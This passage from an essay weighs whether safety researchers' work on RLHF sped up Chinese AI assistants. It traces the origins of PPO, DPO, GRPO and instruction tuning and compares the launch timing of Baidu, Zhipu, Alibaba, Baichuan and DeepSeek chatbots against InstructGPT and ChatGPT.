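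So if DeepMind counts as a capabilities laboratory, Habryka was wrong that none except Anthropic had an RLHF system. Sparrow isn't strong evidence for Christiano's view, though, because DeepMind had taken part in the 2017 experiments and presented Sparrow as a step towards safer AI. Geoffrey Irving, the senior researcher on the project, had started OpenAI's larger effort to use RLHF on language models in 2018 before moving to DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are the best documented of the laboratories that had trained general chat assistants with RLHF by the time ChatGPT came out, and people from the same small circle of safety researchers had worked at all three.

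### Where the components came from

RLHF as Chinese developers used it combined ideas from several groups, and not all of those groups were concerned with safety.

| Component | Who developed it | Main reasons they gave | Safety-motivated research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | University researchers by 2012; OpenAI and DeepMind at larger scale in 2017 | Teaching goals that are hard to write down; in 2017, also the danger of misaligned AI | Not at first; yes in 2017 |
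| PPO | OpenAI, 2017 | A simpler and more reliable algorithm for simulated robots and games | No |
| Instruction tuning | Google and others, 2021 | Better results on unfamiliar tasks | No |
| Preference model pretraining | Anthropic, 2021 | Aligning models with fewer human comparisons | Yes |
| DPO | Stanford, 2023 | Simpler and more stable training than PPO; also safe and controllable AI | Only in part |
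| GRPO | DeepSeek, 2024 | Less memory and computing than PPO | No |

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of task written as instructions, as in Google's FLAN. It was enough to make a basic assistant and did not depend on RLHF. PPO would also have existed without safety research, since Schulman and his colleagues designed it for other problems.

Neither DPO nor GRPO was mainly a response to worries about misaligned AI, but DPO's derivation starts from OpenAI's objective for RLHF, and GRPO modifies PPO for training language models. Without that earlier work, their inventors would have had nothing to simplify. Preference model pretraining is the clearest product of safety research in the table, and probably the easiest to do without. Of the four Chinese developers, only Alibaba reported using it, and its researchers didn't show that it helped.

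The safety researchers' most important contribution was making these pieces work together. Even if others could have supplied each piece, combining them might still have taken years.

RLHF could also have been necessary for ChatGPT without making the base model or the examples any less necessary. A commenter in Christiano's exchange compared this to two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company without the other. If each gets full credit for the company on those grounds, the credit adds up to 200%.

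### The published method and the example of ChatGPT

Chinese developers got the method from OpenAI, which published it in detail in early 2022. In November 2022, they also learned from OpenAI that an assistant made this way could attract an enormous number of users. Because the two came months apart, it is possible to partly separate their effects.

Baidu, China's largest search company, had most of what it needed to build a general assistant before ChatGPT came out. It had been building conversation models called PLATO for several years, and in December 2021 it announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters. OpenAI announced InstructGPT the following month, but Baidu released no general assistant of this kind in 2022. It announced Ernie Bot in February 2023 and presented it on 16 March. That day Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the chatbot wasn't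 perfect and said the company was introducing it then because of market demand.

Zhipu had its base model by the summer of 2022 and cited ChatGPT as a further motive for the fine-tuning and RLHF that followed. Alibaba introduced its first Qwen assistant, called Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese, in April 2023. Baichuan was founded that month. DeepSeek was also a new company, but its parent, High-Flyer, had assembled a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, so High-Flyer's interest in large-scale AI predated ChatGPT.

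Baidu, Zhipu and Alibaba launched no comparable assistant in the ten months between InstructGPT's announcement and ChatGPT's release, but all three launched one within five months of ChatGPT. This pattern suggests that ChatGPT's example influenced the timing of Chinese assistants more than the published method did.

Part of this has other explanations. Ten months is a short time to collect data and train a model, and Zhipu might have launched some kind of assistant in 2023 anyway. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT also supplied answers that others could copy, which made the work cheaper as well as more attractive. These explanations fit Baidu least well, because it had a large model before InstructGPT came out and could afford to hire annotators.

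The idea of building an assistant like ChatGPT could spread faster than reinforcement learning from human feedback because a company needed so little to act on the idea. The first downloadable ChatGLM and Qwen-Chat models were trained mostly on supervised examples. Their developers had seen that people wanted an assistant and used the quickest method they had.

### Why a delay abroad need not mean the same delay in China

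Without the safety researchers, RLHF might have appeared a year or two later in the United States. How much of that delay would have reached China depends on what Chinese developers were waiting for. As a simplification, a Chinese model trained with RLHF comes out at the later of two dates:

release date = max(D + b, M + a)

D is the date a foreign chatbot shows that people want such a product, and b is the time a Chinese company then needs to build its own. M is the date somebody publishes the method, and a is the time needed to learn and apply it.

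Baichuan 2 came out in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Baichuan was only about five months old by then, which suggests that it needed at most five months to build the model using published methods. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022. It could therefore have published InstructGPT as late as April 2023, 15 months after it did, without delaying Baichuan 2, as long as ChatGPT had come out on time.

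Fifteen months is a generous figure. Baichuan's staff and their colleagues at Peking University could have read the papers long before the company existed, and by 2023 they also had other people's code and experience to work from. But the example shows that Chinese developers didn't start using the method as soon as it appeared, so a moderate delay in publication might not have slowed them much.

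It is harder to assume that ChatGPT would have come out on the same date, because OpenAI used RLHF to make it. If Christiano is right, OpenAI could have released a chatbot trained with supervised learning instead, to similar effect, or GPT-4 would have had that effect in March 2023. Chinese labs would then have had an example to follow at most three and a half months later than they did. Zhipu might have released ChatGLM-6B in about July 2023 instead of March, or still in March if it was already committed to building an assistant.

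Habryka thinks a chatbot without RLHF would have been a worse product and might have embarrassed its developer, so ChatGPT's success could have come much later. In that case, Chinese developers would have lacked both ChatGPT's example and the method. Their model launches of early 2023 would have been delayed nearly as long as ChatGPT, even though those first models hardly used RLHF.

The delay in China could also have been longer than the delay abroad. Christiano and his colleagues published their method because they wanted other researchers to take it up. If a company had developed RLHF later to win customers, it might have kept the method secret. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out how the company had trained the model, citing competition and safety.

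Chinese developers would still have had supervised fine-tuning, answers to copy, and the papers from Heidelberg and Darmstadt. They could also have worked out a method themselves, as DeepSeek's later invention of GRPO suggests. But Zheng and colleagues at Fudan had trouble keeping PPO stable in 2023 even though they could start from OpenAI's and Anthropic's settings. A team with only a competitor's chatbot to study would first have had to discover that the chatbot had been trained on human comparisons.
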